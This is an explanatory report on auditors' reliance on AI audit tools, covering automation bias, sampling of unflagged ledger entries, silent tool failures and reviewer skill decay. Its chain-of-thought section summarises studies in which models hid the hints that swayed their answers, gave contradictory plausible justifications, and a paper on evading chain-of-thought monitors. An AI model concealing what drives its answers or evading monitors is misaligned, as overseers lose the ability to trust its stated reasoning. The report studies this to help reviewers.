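### Explanations and chains of thought

An alternative is to show reviewers the tool's reasons, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations often fail to help people spot bad advice. Participants judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept its answer whether or not it was correct.

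In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with AI advice. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong advice when the explanations made checking it much easier than solving the maze unaided. Unlike a paragraph on why the pump entry is low-risk, a link to the delivery clause in the contract makes the entry easier to check, because the associate can read the clause in a minute.

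SHAP values, like those that Svanberg and colleagues calculated for the Swedish pension records, help with the second step of an investigation but not with the fourth. They can show that the manual posting contributed more than the date to the pump entry's score, but they contain no evidence about the delivery. Data scientists have more training in statistics than most auditors, yet *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found that those using SHAP and a similar tool trusted the output too much and that few could describe it accurately.

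The FRC suggests that a language model's output could include its chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering, with references to the information considered. The FRC wants this to prevent misinterpretation, such as mistaking a summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of everything in them. It may help with that, but using it to check whether the answer is right is riskier, because the text may leave out what actually determined the answer.

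Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The finance manager's description of the pump entry could act as a similar hint, leading a tool to the "low concern" rating while its chain of thought discusses only the contract price.

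Models give misleading reasons much less often without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This method detects only reasoning that produces contradictory answers, so it probably misses other kinds of unfaithful explanation.

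Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a chain of thought is more informative when the model could not reach the answer without it. A calculation across 12 contracts might be such a task. Rating one journal entry as low concern probably isn't, since a model could do that immediately and write the reasons afterwards. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to the tools that audit firms now use.

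The references in the FRC's suggestion are more useful to an auditor than the reasoning, because she can check them against documents. Each one should lead to the original passage and show who supplied the document. In the pump case, the associate would then see that, apart from the contract price, the only support for the "low concern" rating was a line the finance manager had typed.

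## Checking the cases that were never flagged

The associate at the pump manufacturer found two wrongly dated deliveries, worth £410,000 together, that the audit tool had not flagged. She found them only because a flagged entry led her to their cause. In the million-entry example, the higher threshold leaves 60 errors among 998,860 unflagged entries, and most of those errors will have no link to a flagged item. An entry may go unflagged because it is correct, because the test does not cover its type of error, or because it never reached the tool, and the list of flagged items does not show which.

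### What auditors owe the unflagged entries

The IAASB does not expect the test alone to prompt auditors to follow up unflagged items, but they still need enough evidence about the whole population, including those items. That evidence can come from testing elsewhere in the audit or from separate procedures. A team therefore does not have to open the 998,860 entries one by one, but it cannot rely on the absence of a flag as its only evidence about them. The guidance does not specify how much other evidence is enough.

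Performance materiality still applies. Suppose it is £700,000 and the 60 unflagged errors are false sales averaging £15,000. Each is small, but together they overstate revenue by £900,000, which is more than performance materiality. The IAASB lists several reasons why a full-population test can miss such errors, including that the tool may be designed to find unusual trends rather than misstatements, or may not address the risk that managers override the company's controls.

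### Missing what an automated aid does not announce

Researchers divide errors caused by automation bias into commission errors, in which people follow an automated aid's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. When monitoring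 was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied.

An audit tool usually behaves the same way from week to week, and its users have plenty of other work. The experiment suggests that a manager should give someone separate time to check unflagged entries, rather than asking associates to monitor them while clearing the queue.

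*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Eighty students responded to 100 events on a simulated flight, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced all but six of the events. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
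| Events missed, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid performed better overall, but they missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. The overall score alone would have made the aid look like a success. Skitka's discussion puts the accuracy of students with the aid at 65% on these events, but they missed an average of 2.44 out of six, which is 59% accuracy. Aviation Today (2000), describing the version published in 1999, also reports the 41% error rate.

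On average, the students believed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so a belief that the aid was perfect does not explain why they missed these events. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to miss more.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked with the aid, either alone or in pairs. They missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Neither a second person nor training about omission errors made a significant difference. The training did reduce commission errors, so a course on automation bias might make auditors more careful about a tool's ratings without making them look at what it leaves out. Skitka also tested an on-screen "Verify" message, which had no effect. The message appeared only with the aid's announcements, so it could hardly have helped with events the aid didn't announce.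 The second student in each pair was also doing multiplication problems, and a partner with no other task might have noticed more.

Professional pilots are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly computerised aircraft on simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. Skitka reports that the bias persisted in a later simulator study of pilots working in pairs. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots in one set of trials shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they said afterwards that such a warning was not enough by itself to justify doing so. An auditor who says she would never rely on the tool alone may likewise do so in practice.

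The students had the gauges in front of them, but an auditor sees an unflagged entry only if she opens it, which could make omission errors more likely in an audit. However, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, while an audit team has weeks and usually carries out other tests on the same balance. The experiment on inherited tests that NC State publicised gave auditors a red flag to follow up, so it can't show how they treat entries without one. The effect probably runs in the same direction for auditors, but the 41% figure can't be applied to them.

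### More recent evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also bases its claim that people overlook unflagged problems on aviation and monitoring tasks with non-AI automation. Many newer experiments test only whether people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the United States Military Academy with the general public, could not measure omission errors because participants could act only after a prompt.

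*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* examined how well professional readers found lesions in images from a camera that the patient swallows. They missed 1.2% of 1,550 lesions with AI assistance, compared with 13.6% without it. But with assistance, they recorded only lesions that the software had flagged. They may have stopped looking elsewhere, or the software may have left them very little to find.

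In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. When they had one, they concentrated on the code it mentioned. They reported more trivial problems than in manual reviews, but no more of the serious ones. An associate who receives 1,140 flagged entries may likewise read those closely and assume the rest of the ledger needs no checking.

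AI tools can also leave out problems they are able to detect. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, when given a narrow task, omit safety-critical findings they would otherwise report. A team that asks a model only to find refund rights in contracts shouldn't assume it would also mention a suspicious delivery date.

### What a random sample can show

The obvious check is to open some unflagged entries at random. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance that n random entries are all correct is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

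95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

A sample of 300 with no errors is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 1%, or about 10,000 wrong entries in this ledger. The table below also shows the chance of finding at least one of the 60 errors the ledger actually contains.

| Random entries checked | Hours at 15 minutes each | Most errors consistent with a clean sample | Chance of finding at least one of the 60 |
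|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | about 10,000 | 2% |
| 3,000 | 750 | about 1,000 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 12,500 | about 60 | 95% |

Checking 50,000 entries would take one person about seven years. Lowering the threshold instead would take about 2,260 extra hours and find 40 of the 60 errors.

Random checks are much better at revealing a large failure than a small one. If a fault made the tool wrongly pass 5% of the entries in a ledger, a random sample of 60 entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The person checking would still have to recognise what was wrong with it.

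Auditors can improve their chances of finding false sales by selecting entries in proportion to their value. Suppose the unflagged entries are sales worth £80 million in total, and the team wants to rule out an overstatement of more than £1 million. It would need to check 3 × £80 million ÷ £1 million, or 240 entries, and find no errors, which would take 60 hours. Since the 60 false sales average £15,000 in a ledger where the average entry is £80, this selection would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. A single false sale of £15,000 would still have less than a 5% chance of being selected, and an unrecorded sale would have no chance because it has no value in the ledger.

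The rarer the errors, the larger the sample needed to find one. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examined what would happen if AI closed the screening mammograms that it judged normal. Those 85,220 mammograms included 223 cancers (0.26%), so a random sample of about 1,150 would probably contain at least one, compared with 50,000 for the ledger errors.

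The same study also compared the AI's misses with those of radiologists. Radiologists had also missed 82 of the 223 cancers in ordinary screening, leaving 141 that only the AI would have missed. The AI had also kept for human reading 66 cancers that radiologists originally missed, and they might catch some of those on another reading. An audit team could make a similar comparison on old files, but its counts would be much less complete because many accounting errors are never discovered.

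### Looking where errors are more likely

Sampling entries that score just below the threshold is likely to find more errors than sampling all the unflagged entries. A random 1,000 of the 9,038 entries between the two thresholds would contain about four errors on average, compared with 0.06 in a random 1,000 of all the unflagged entries. If the sample contains several errors, the team has a good reason to lower the threshold. But this method depends on the tool's scores, so it will not find the 20 errors that score below the lower threshold.

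A second method can find errors the first one missed if it tends to miss different cases. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists found 105 cancers and the software found another 10. If the software had replaced one of the radiologists, the pair would have missed four or five of the 115. The study supports adding a method more than replacing one, although the extra reader also produced more positive results for people to assess.

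Different methods can still miss many of the same kinds of cases. According to *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, masses accounted for about 41% of the cancers missed by AI and 42% of those missed by people, though people missed relatively more calcifications.

Several methods can agree and all be wrong. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 head scans, and two radiologists and three AI tools agreed that 3,517 of them showed no bleeding. The researchers re-examined only the other 385. They found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed, but their figures omit any bleed that all five missed. Even if they had re-examined a random 300 of the 3,517 scans and found no bleeds, up to about 35 could still have remained among the 3,517.

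Auditors can also estimate how many errors the tool misses by comparing its flags with the results of a second method. Suppose the second method, applied to the whole ledger, finds 50 errors, and the tool had flagged 35 of them. This suggests the tool catches 70% of errors. If the tool's flagged items contained 140 errors, the ledger should contain about 200, with 60 unflagged. The calculation assumes that the two methods miss errors independently. If both miss the same well-disguised sales, the true total is higher.

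A second test is more likely to be independent of the first if it uses different data. At the pump manufacturer, it could compare the carrier's delivery dates with the ledger dates for every December sale. This would flag all three wrongly dated sales, including the two that the billing system had posted in the usual way. A second program that reads the same ledger would probably pass those two again.

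The second method should also run without access to the first one's results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies whether a language model looking for security flaws relies too heavily on another program's assurances. One remedy it tests is having the model commit to an answer before seeing those assurances.

A language model may not reliably find what is missing from a document. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models checking AI-written clinical notes were poor at detecting omissions, and none of the five kinds of remedy tested made their detection usable. The paper cites another study in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors. That study used a different task, but its results give no reason to expect that a quick human read-through would solve the problem.

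Other audit work on the same balance may be the easiest evidence to obtain. Suppose the pump manufacturer's customers signed for pumps worth £79.25 million during the year, at contract prices. The ledger shows £80.3 million, so the auditors know that £1.05 million needs an explanation without opening any unflagged entries. The comparison does not identify the wrong entries, and it could miss two errors that cancel out.

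To find unrecorded sales, auditors have to start with records outside the ledger, such as delivery notes, and trace them to the entries. *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* deals with a similar problem. If a faulty process leaves out critical inputs, the standards require auditors to use tests that can identify what is missing. A larger sample from the faulty process does not meet that requirement.

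A team can also plant known errors to test the tool rather than its reviewers. It copies the ledger, adds 100 invented misstatements to the copy and runs the tool on it. If the tool flags 70, it probably catches 60% to 78% of such errors. With 140 real errors already found, this implies that roughly 40 to 90 remain unflagged. If the team had instead found no errors in a random sample of 300 entries, there could still have been up to 10,000 unflagged errors. As in a test of reviewers, the result applies only to errors like the planted ones.

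These methods complement one another. For the million-entry ledger, a reasonable plan might be to select 240 entries by value, sample the band below the threshold and run a planted-error test. The team could then spend most of its remaining time on evidence from outside the ledger, which can reveal errors the other checks would all miss.

### When the tool fails silently

A tool that receives the wrong data may produce a normal-looking report, which makes the problem harder to notice than a crash. The FRC warns that a faulty component, such as a data connector, can leave an AI system working with incomplete information. Components may also fail to pass data to each other or interpret the same content differently. Suppose the client's billing system starts using the code "CR" for credit sales, but the tool still reads it as "customer refund". A test that excludes refunds would then skip those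 sales without reporting a fault.

Different failures need different checks:

| Silent failure | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The feed leaves out one warehouse | Compare the number and value of entries in the tool with the client's ledger, warehouse by warehouse |
| A renamed field arrives blank | Count the blank fields and compare with the previous run |
| A code changes its meaning | Trace a few entries of each type back to the original documents |
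| The tool stops partway through | Compare the number of entries tested with the number received |
| An update changes the scores | Run the same set of known errors and correct entries before and after the update |

A random sample can also help, but the team has to draw it from the client's ledger, because the tool's list of unflagged items doesn't include entries from the missing warehouse.

A sudden fall in the number of flagged items is another warning sign, though a busy team may welcome it. At the higher threshold, the test flags 1,140 entries a year, an average of 95 a month. If flagged items occurred evenly and independently, chance alone would rarely bring a month's total below about 75, so a month with 40 would need an explanation. Real ledgers are busier at some times of year, so the team should compare each month's count with the same month in earlier years and with the total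 number of entries that month.

This check is weak for small parts of a company. A warehouse that averages two flagged items a month will have none in about one month in seven by chance, so a single empty month is little evidence that its feed has failed. The team can learn more by putting a few known errors from that warehouse through a test copy of the whole feed, starting at the billing system, because errors loaded directly into the tool would bypass the connection that may have failed.

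## Keeping experienced reviewers able to work without the tool

Suppose one of these checks shows in January that the retailer's audit tool has missed a whole warehouse since October. The supplier needs six weeks to repair the data feed, but the auditors have to report in five. The audit manager will probably ask experienced staff to test the warehouse by hand, as they did before the firm bought the tool. Some of them haven't done this work for years.

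### What fades first

Research outside auditing gives reason to doubt that these staff can work without the tool as well as they once did. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a quantitative review of earlier work, found that people who stop practising lose cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones, as summarised by Gan and Gan (2026) in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Checking a sale against its documents is almost entirely cognitive work, and its purpose is accuracy.

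According to Gan and Gan, Casner and colleagues found in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) that airline pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. A pilot might still hold the aircraft steady but have more trouble working out what to do next. Likewise, an auditor who has relied on a tool for years may still be able to match an invoice to a delivery note but be slower to see which document would settle a doubtful sale.

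Recent practice may preserve manual skill better than long experience does. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flying experience or the time since flight school. If auditors are similar, a partner with 25 years in the profession may work less well without the tool than a manager who traced sales by hand last spring. The study is correlational, though, and pilots who practise more may differ in other ways.

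### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most direct evidence on professionals who use AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search the bowel with a camera, partly for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without such software at four centres in Poland, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the figures. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after statistical adjustment for other factors (odds ratio 0.69, where 1 would mean no change).

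The comparison was not randomised, so lost skill is only one possible explanation. According to the review, the mix of patients may have changed, and seasonal variation or longer trends could have affected a comparison of three months on either side. The doctors may also have made less effort when the software was off, which would be a problem of attention that practice would not fix.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more.

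| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After its removal, their detection rate was higher than at the start, mostly because three doctors with below-average rates performed few procedures in the last phase. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the rise almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03). The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed across the phases.

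The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also measured different outcomes. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent and reports that many of the extra lesions found with the software are very small adenomas. If doctors stopped looking for those, a count of polyps of 5 mm or more might not show it.

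The software did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so perhaps they never relied on it much and had no reason to lose skill. The average for the six doctors also obscures large differences between them. One doctor's rate fell from 36% to 28% between the first and last phases, while another's rose from 14% to 28%, although that doctor performed only 47 procedures in the last phase. A firm that tests its auditors should therefore expect some to keep their skills much better than others.

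### The accounting firm that lost its software

The case closest to auditing comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, which *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) calls AccComp. The researchers were interviewing its staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with work they used to leave to a program. The study eventually included 25 interviews with 16 people, held between 2016 and 2020.

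One unit of AccComp kept the books of other companies, including records of fixed assets such as buildings, machines and vehicles. A company spreads the cost of a fixed asset over the years it is used, and accountants call each year's share depreciation. In AccComp's country, depreciation can differ between a company's accounts and its tax return, so accountants have to track the difference every year. If they don't, the two sets of figures diverge and the cause becomes hard to trace.

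Until 2008, accounting for fixed assets took AccComp's accountants a lot of manual work. The firm then bought a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. An accountant entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and FAMSyst calculated the rest. It also produced a report laid out like the official tax form and drafted answers to questions the tax office might ask. In 2015, managers replaced it with a general accounting system because they wanted one platform for the whole company. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

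The accountants found that they no longer knew how to calculate and report some kinds of depreciation. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from FAMSyst's report. More seriously, the accountants had forgotten, or had never known, that the differences between tax and accounting depreciation had to be recorded. FAMSyst had done this automatically, and after the switch nobody did it.

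*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the case, explains how this step disappeared. While the new system was being planned, someone called the function a luxury feature, and the firm left it out without understanding what it did. The accountants could not object because they did not know enough about FAMSyst's work to list what the new system would need. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax office began to ask about balance sheets that did not match, and one client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures at all.

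For seven years nobody had noticed the loss, mainly because FAMSyst worked well. The tax office had fewer questions than before, which the accountants took as confirmation. The firm saved time and saw no bad results, so its managers did not test anyone's skills. They did appoint one accountant as "key user" to attend outside courses and pass on what she learned, but attendance was optional for the others. She left soon after the firm dropped FAMSyst, taking most of the remaining expertise with her.

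Rinta-Kahila and colleagues identify three habits that the accountants gave up. Each suggests a question that an audit manager could ask long before a tool fails:

| Habit | What happened at AccComp | Question for an audit reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Following what the software does | The accountants rarely opened the screens that explained its calculations | Which steps does the tool carry out between the client's data and the list of flagged items? |
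| Keeping one's own knowledge up to date | One accountant often stopped listening in training because the software already contained the rules | What changed in the accounting rules this year, and which entries does it affect? |
| Checking the output | They sent reports to the tax office without examining them and pasted in the drafted replies | When did you last find something wrong in the tool's output, and how? |

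The researchers explain the decline by noting that accountants can make a tiresome job easier either by getting better at it, which takes a long time, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. Accountants who hand it over lose the practice that would have made them better. When the results are good, both they and their managers become less willing to spend time on skills that seem unnecessary. FAMSyst's explanation screens did not prevent this, and the researchers think the screens may even have encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could look things up if they had to.

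Recovery was slow. AccComp first paid FAMSyst's supplier to trace the missing differences and correct the tax reports, because it would otherwise have faced sanctions. The accountants studied the law and the old program's manual, and opened past clients' records in an offline copy of the program to work out how it had reached its figures. They asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the tax rules. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. The unit also changed how it shared knowledge, so that colleagues would turn to each other first and to the team leader only as a last resort.

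Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, and they described the loss from memory. Nobody had measured their skills in 2008 or 2014. According to the 2018 paper, one of the four had not handled fixed assets before FAMSyst arrived, so part of the apparent loss was skill that person had never learned.

The case probably still applies to auditors better than the flying and colonoscopy studies do. AccComp's staff interpreted rules and answered for figures that software had produced, much as auditors do. But they prepared reports, whereas auditors check other people's, and FAMSyst was almost never wrong. An audit tool that flags hundreds of harmless items gives its users more reason to keep thinking, at least about the items it flags.

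Earlier research on auditors found similar results, though not in every study. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) cite studies in which long-term users of computerised decision aids knew less, both about facts and rules and about how to carry out the work. They also cite a study of company-wide planning software that found no deskilling, and another in which employees lost knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the system, which is useful only while the system is available.

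### Why a better tool can leave weaker reviewers

AccComp became dependent partly through complacency. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at Redwood Research, argue that a firm could become dependent too by calculating its costs carefully. They built a mathematical model of an organisation that checks work with the help of software. The results below come from this model, not from measurements of real teams.

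In the model, three sources of evidence help to detect an error: basic evidence that anyone could use, the reviewers' trained skill, and the automated checker. The model measures each in units of d′ squared, where d′ is the index of how well someone tells errors from harmless items, and adds them up:

d′² = basic evidence + skill + checker

Detection improves as the total rises, but once the total is high, more evidence adds very little. The following figures, calculated from the model's formula, show how one extra unit of skill affects detection by a moderately skilled team. The team has 0.25 units of basic evidence and 2.46 of skill, and it wrongly questions 5% of correct items.

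| | Errors detected now | With one more unit of skill |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50% | 61% |
| Least informative checker (2.25 units) | 72% | 79% |
| Most informative checker (16 units) | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Skill fades each period unless practice or training replaces it, and both cost money. Practice is expensive because people check by hand more slowly than the software does. An organisation with the best checker would pay this cost to gain a tenth of a percentage point on an ordinary day. The skill would be worth far more during an interruption, but interruptions are uncommon, so that benefit counts for less.

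Gan and Gan then let three organisations choose how much practice to keep. Each bears the full harm of its errors and tries to minimise the total cost of practice, training and undetected errors.

| | Least informative checker | Intermediate | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
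| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After five periods without it | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After ten periods without it | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker detects nearly all errors until the checker fails, then misses almost four in five. People with no task-specific training would do only slightly worse, missing 87.4%. The organisation starts retraining at once and nearly catches up after ten periods, but an audit team may have to sign its opinion before then.

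This organisation has still chosen well by its own standard. Averaged over good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the least informative checker. That average does not help a client whose audit falls in a bad period. The checker in this illustration is out of action about a fifth of the time. A commercial audit tool should fail much less often, so a firm that reasoned the same way would keep up even less practice.

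Long interruptions also distort the timing of training. In one version of the model, chance alone determines whether the checker works in each period, and a first unit of skill has a value of 2.46 whether the checker is working or not. If the total downtime stays the same but comes in longer stretches, the value falls to 1.98 while the checker works and rises to 4.38 once it has failed. The organisation therefore has less reason to train while the checker works, which is when training could still be completed before the next failure.

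The result depends on the assumption that skill and software can replace each other. Gan and Gan accept that some tools make expert judgement more valuable. A tool that finds every unusual contract clause but cannot interpret any would give experts more to do. The model also leaves out the possibility that reviewers defer to a software checker when it is working.

In the model, when the organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm from missed errors, it keeps much less skill, and its detection at the start of a failure drops from 50% to 23%. This result may apply to audit firms in particular, because investors and lenders bear much of the harm from a misstatement that auditors miss. A firm that considers only its own costs may therefore keep too little practice, even by the model's standard.

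Alternatively, a firm can set a minimum detection rate, such as half of all errors, for when the tool is unavailable. In the model, this adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations already have enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, it adds about 15% to total costs. With a minimum, the firm also doesn't need to estimate how often a rare failure will occur.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

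A manager might prefer to retrain people only when the tool fails. But training takes time to work, and the remaining skill goes on fading in the meantime. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a team that needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure begins. The team has to make four decisions before then:

| Decision | Skill if the team starts at 1 | Skill if it starts at 1.372 |
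|---|---|---|
| At the time of the failure | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| One period later | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Two periods later | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Three periods later | 0.729 | 1.000 |

If a team keeps 90% of its skill each period and waits three periods, it needs to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372 times the required skill. A team that has exactly the required skill on the day of the failure will be below standard at the next decision.

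The 10% loss and the length of a period are hypothetical. The reserve can be smaller if trained people are already due to join the team, if the tool will be back sooner, or if manual work during the failure keeps skills up. The last seems likely for auditors who are suddenly testing a warehouse by hand.

### Practice rules for reactors and airliners

The law already requires recent practice in two industries. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactors. A licensed operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter (56 or 60 hours). An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Every operator also takes an annual operating test and practises specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

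The rule for airline pilots is simpler. A pilot may not serve on a type of aircraft without having made at least three takeoffs and landings in it in the past 90 days. This ensures some recent activity but does not set how much of the flight the pilot should fly by hand.

Encouragement alone seems weak. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, urged airlines to include manual flight in operations and training, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government inspectors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. An audit firm that encourages manual testing without recording it would have the same difficulty determining how often its reviewers do it.

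The nuclear and aviation industries both count activity, such as shifts in the control room or landings. Completing these does not prove that someone could detect a particular fault, so the reactor rules also require a test.

### An equivalent for an audit team

An audit team could adapt the reactor rules, as in the version below for ten experienced reviewers (the associates and managers who clear flagged items or check that work). No study supports these exact hours, so a firm should adjust them based on its test results.

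| | Reactor operators | Audit reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | 56 or 60 hours a quarter | 12 hours of manual testing a quarter |
| Test | Once a year | 20 cases without the tool, twice a year |
| Abnormal events | Specified events every year | One day a year completing an audit test without the tool |
| Return after falling short | 40 supervised hours | 8 supervised hours and a new test |

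In manual work, a reviewer traces entries from the client's ledger to contracts, delivery records and payments without seeing the tool's flags or scores. Much of this can be work the team needs to do anyway. For example, the 60-hour check of 240 unflagged sales would give each of the ten reviewers six hours of practice. Because most of those sales are correct, the reviewers should also work through old cases that contain known errors and see the answers afterwards. The team should record what each person tested, because a timesheet entry for "manual work" doesn't show this.

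The quarterly minimum matters because audit work is seasonal. A reviewer who does all 48 hours in July may have lost some of the benefit by January, when most clients close their books.

In an unaided test, each reviewer receives ten entries with errors and ten correct ones, all new to them, and decides which to pursue. Someone outside the team prepares the cases and settles the right answers in advance. The correct entries are necessary because a reviewer who pursued everything would otherwise get full marks. The cases should also resemble those reviewers would face if the tool failed. If the most likely cause of failure is a client's move to a new billing system, the test should include records from an unfamiliar system.

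The firm has to decide how well reviewers must perform without the tool. Suppose it wants them to detect 70% of errors while pursuing no more than 10% of correct entries. Under the assumptions of the reserve example and the model's figure for basic evidence, the team would need to detect about 79% today to still detect 70% at the fourth decision after a failure.

Ten reviewers with 20 cases each give the firm 100 errors and 100 correct entries. If they catch 79 of the errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 86%, which is just enough to show that the team meets its requirement. As with planted errors, ten errors per reviewer are too few to judge one person. A single test also cannot show whether the team has declined slightly since the last one. Gan and Gan calculate that a test of this size would not detect the loss of skill that their model predicts for one period.

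The firm can learn more from the same kind of cases by also scoring the tool alone and the reviewers with the tool. In the model, the reviewers' score without the tool plus the tool's own score should equal their score together. The reviewers in the intermediate organisation have 2.71 units without the tool and the tool has 6.25, so together they should reach 8.96. If a real team falls well short, the reviewers may be deferring to the tool, or both may be relying on the same evidence. Part of the gap can also arise because the tool gives only a flag, not a graded score.

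The test cases would not have revealed AccComp's worst problem. Its accountants did not know that a step was missing, and test cases cannot check for a step that their writer has also forgotten. Once a year, on a quiet day in autumn, the reviewers should therefore take a small set of raw client data and complete an audit test by hand. Someone should then compare each of their steps with what the tool does. If the tool removes cancelled sales before testing and no reviewer thought to do so, the comparison will reveal the gap.

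A reviewer who scores low on the test should first be given another 20 cases, because the low score could be due to chance. If she scores badly again, she works for eight hours beside a colleague who passed and then takes a new test. In the meantime she can keep clearing items with the tool, but a second person should check any work she does without it. A reviewer who misses the quarterly hours also does the eight supervised hours and takes a new test.

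If the whole team fails, the firm should stop listing "experienced staff" as its backup for the tool until the team has retrained. It could arrange a second tool that uses different data, or ask another office for help, although staff there may have lost the same skills if they use the same software. It could also plan to delay its audit opinion.

A team that loses its tool before retraining can partly compensate by pursuing weaker suspicions. In the model, the organisation with the best checker raises its detection rate at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6% if it accepts false alarms on 20% of correct items instead of 5%. For the retailer's warehouse, that would mean many more telephone calls about harmless sales, and the manager would need to find staff to make them.

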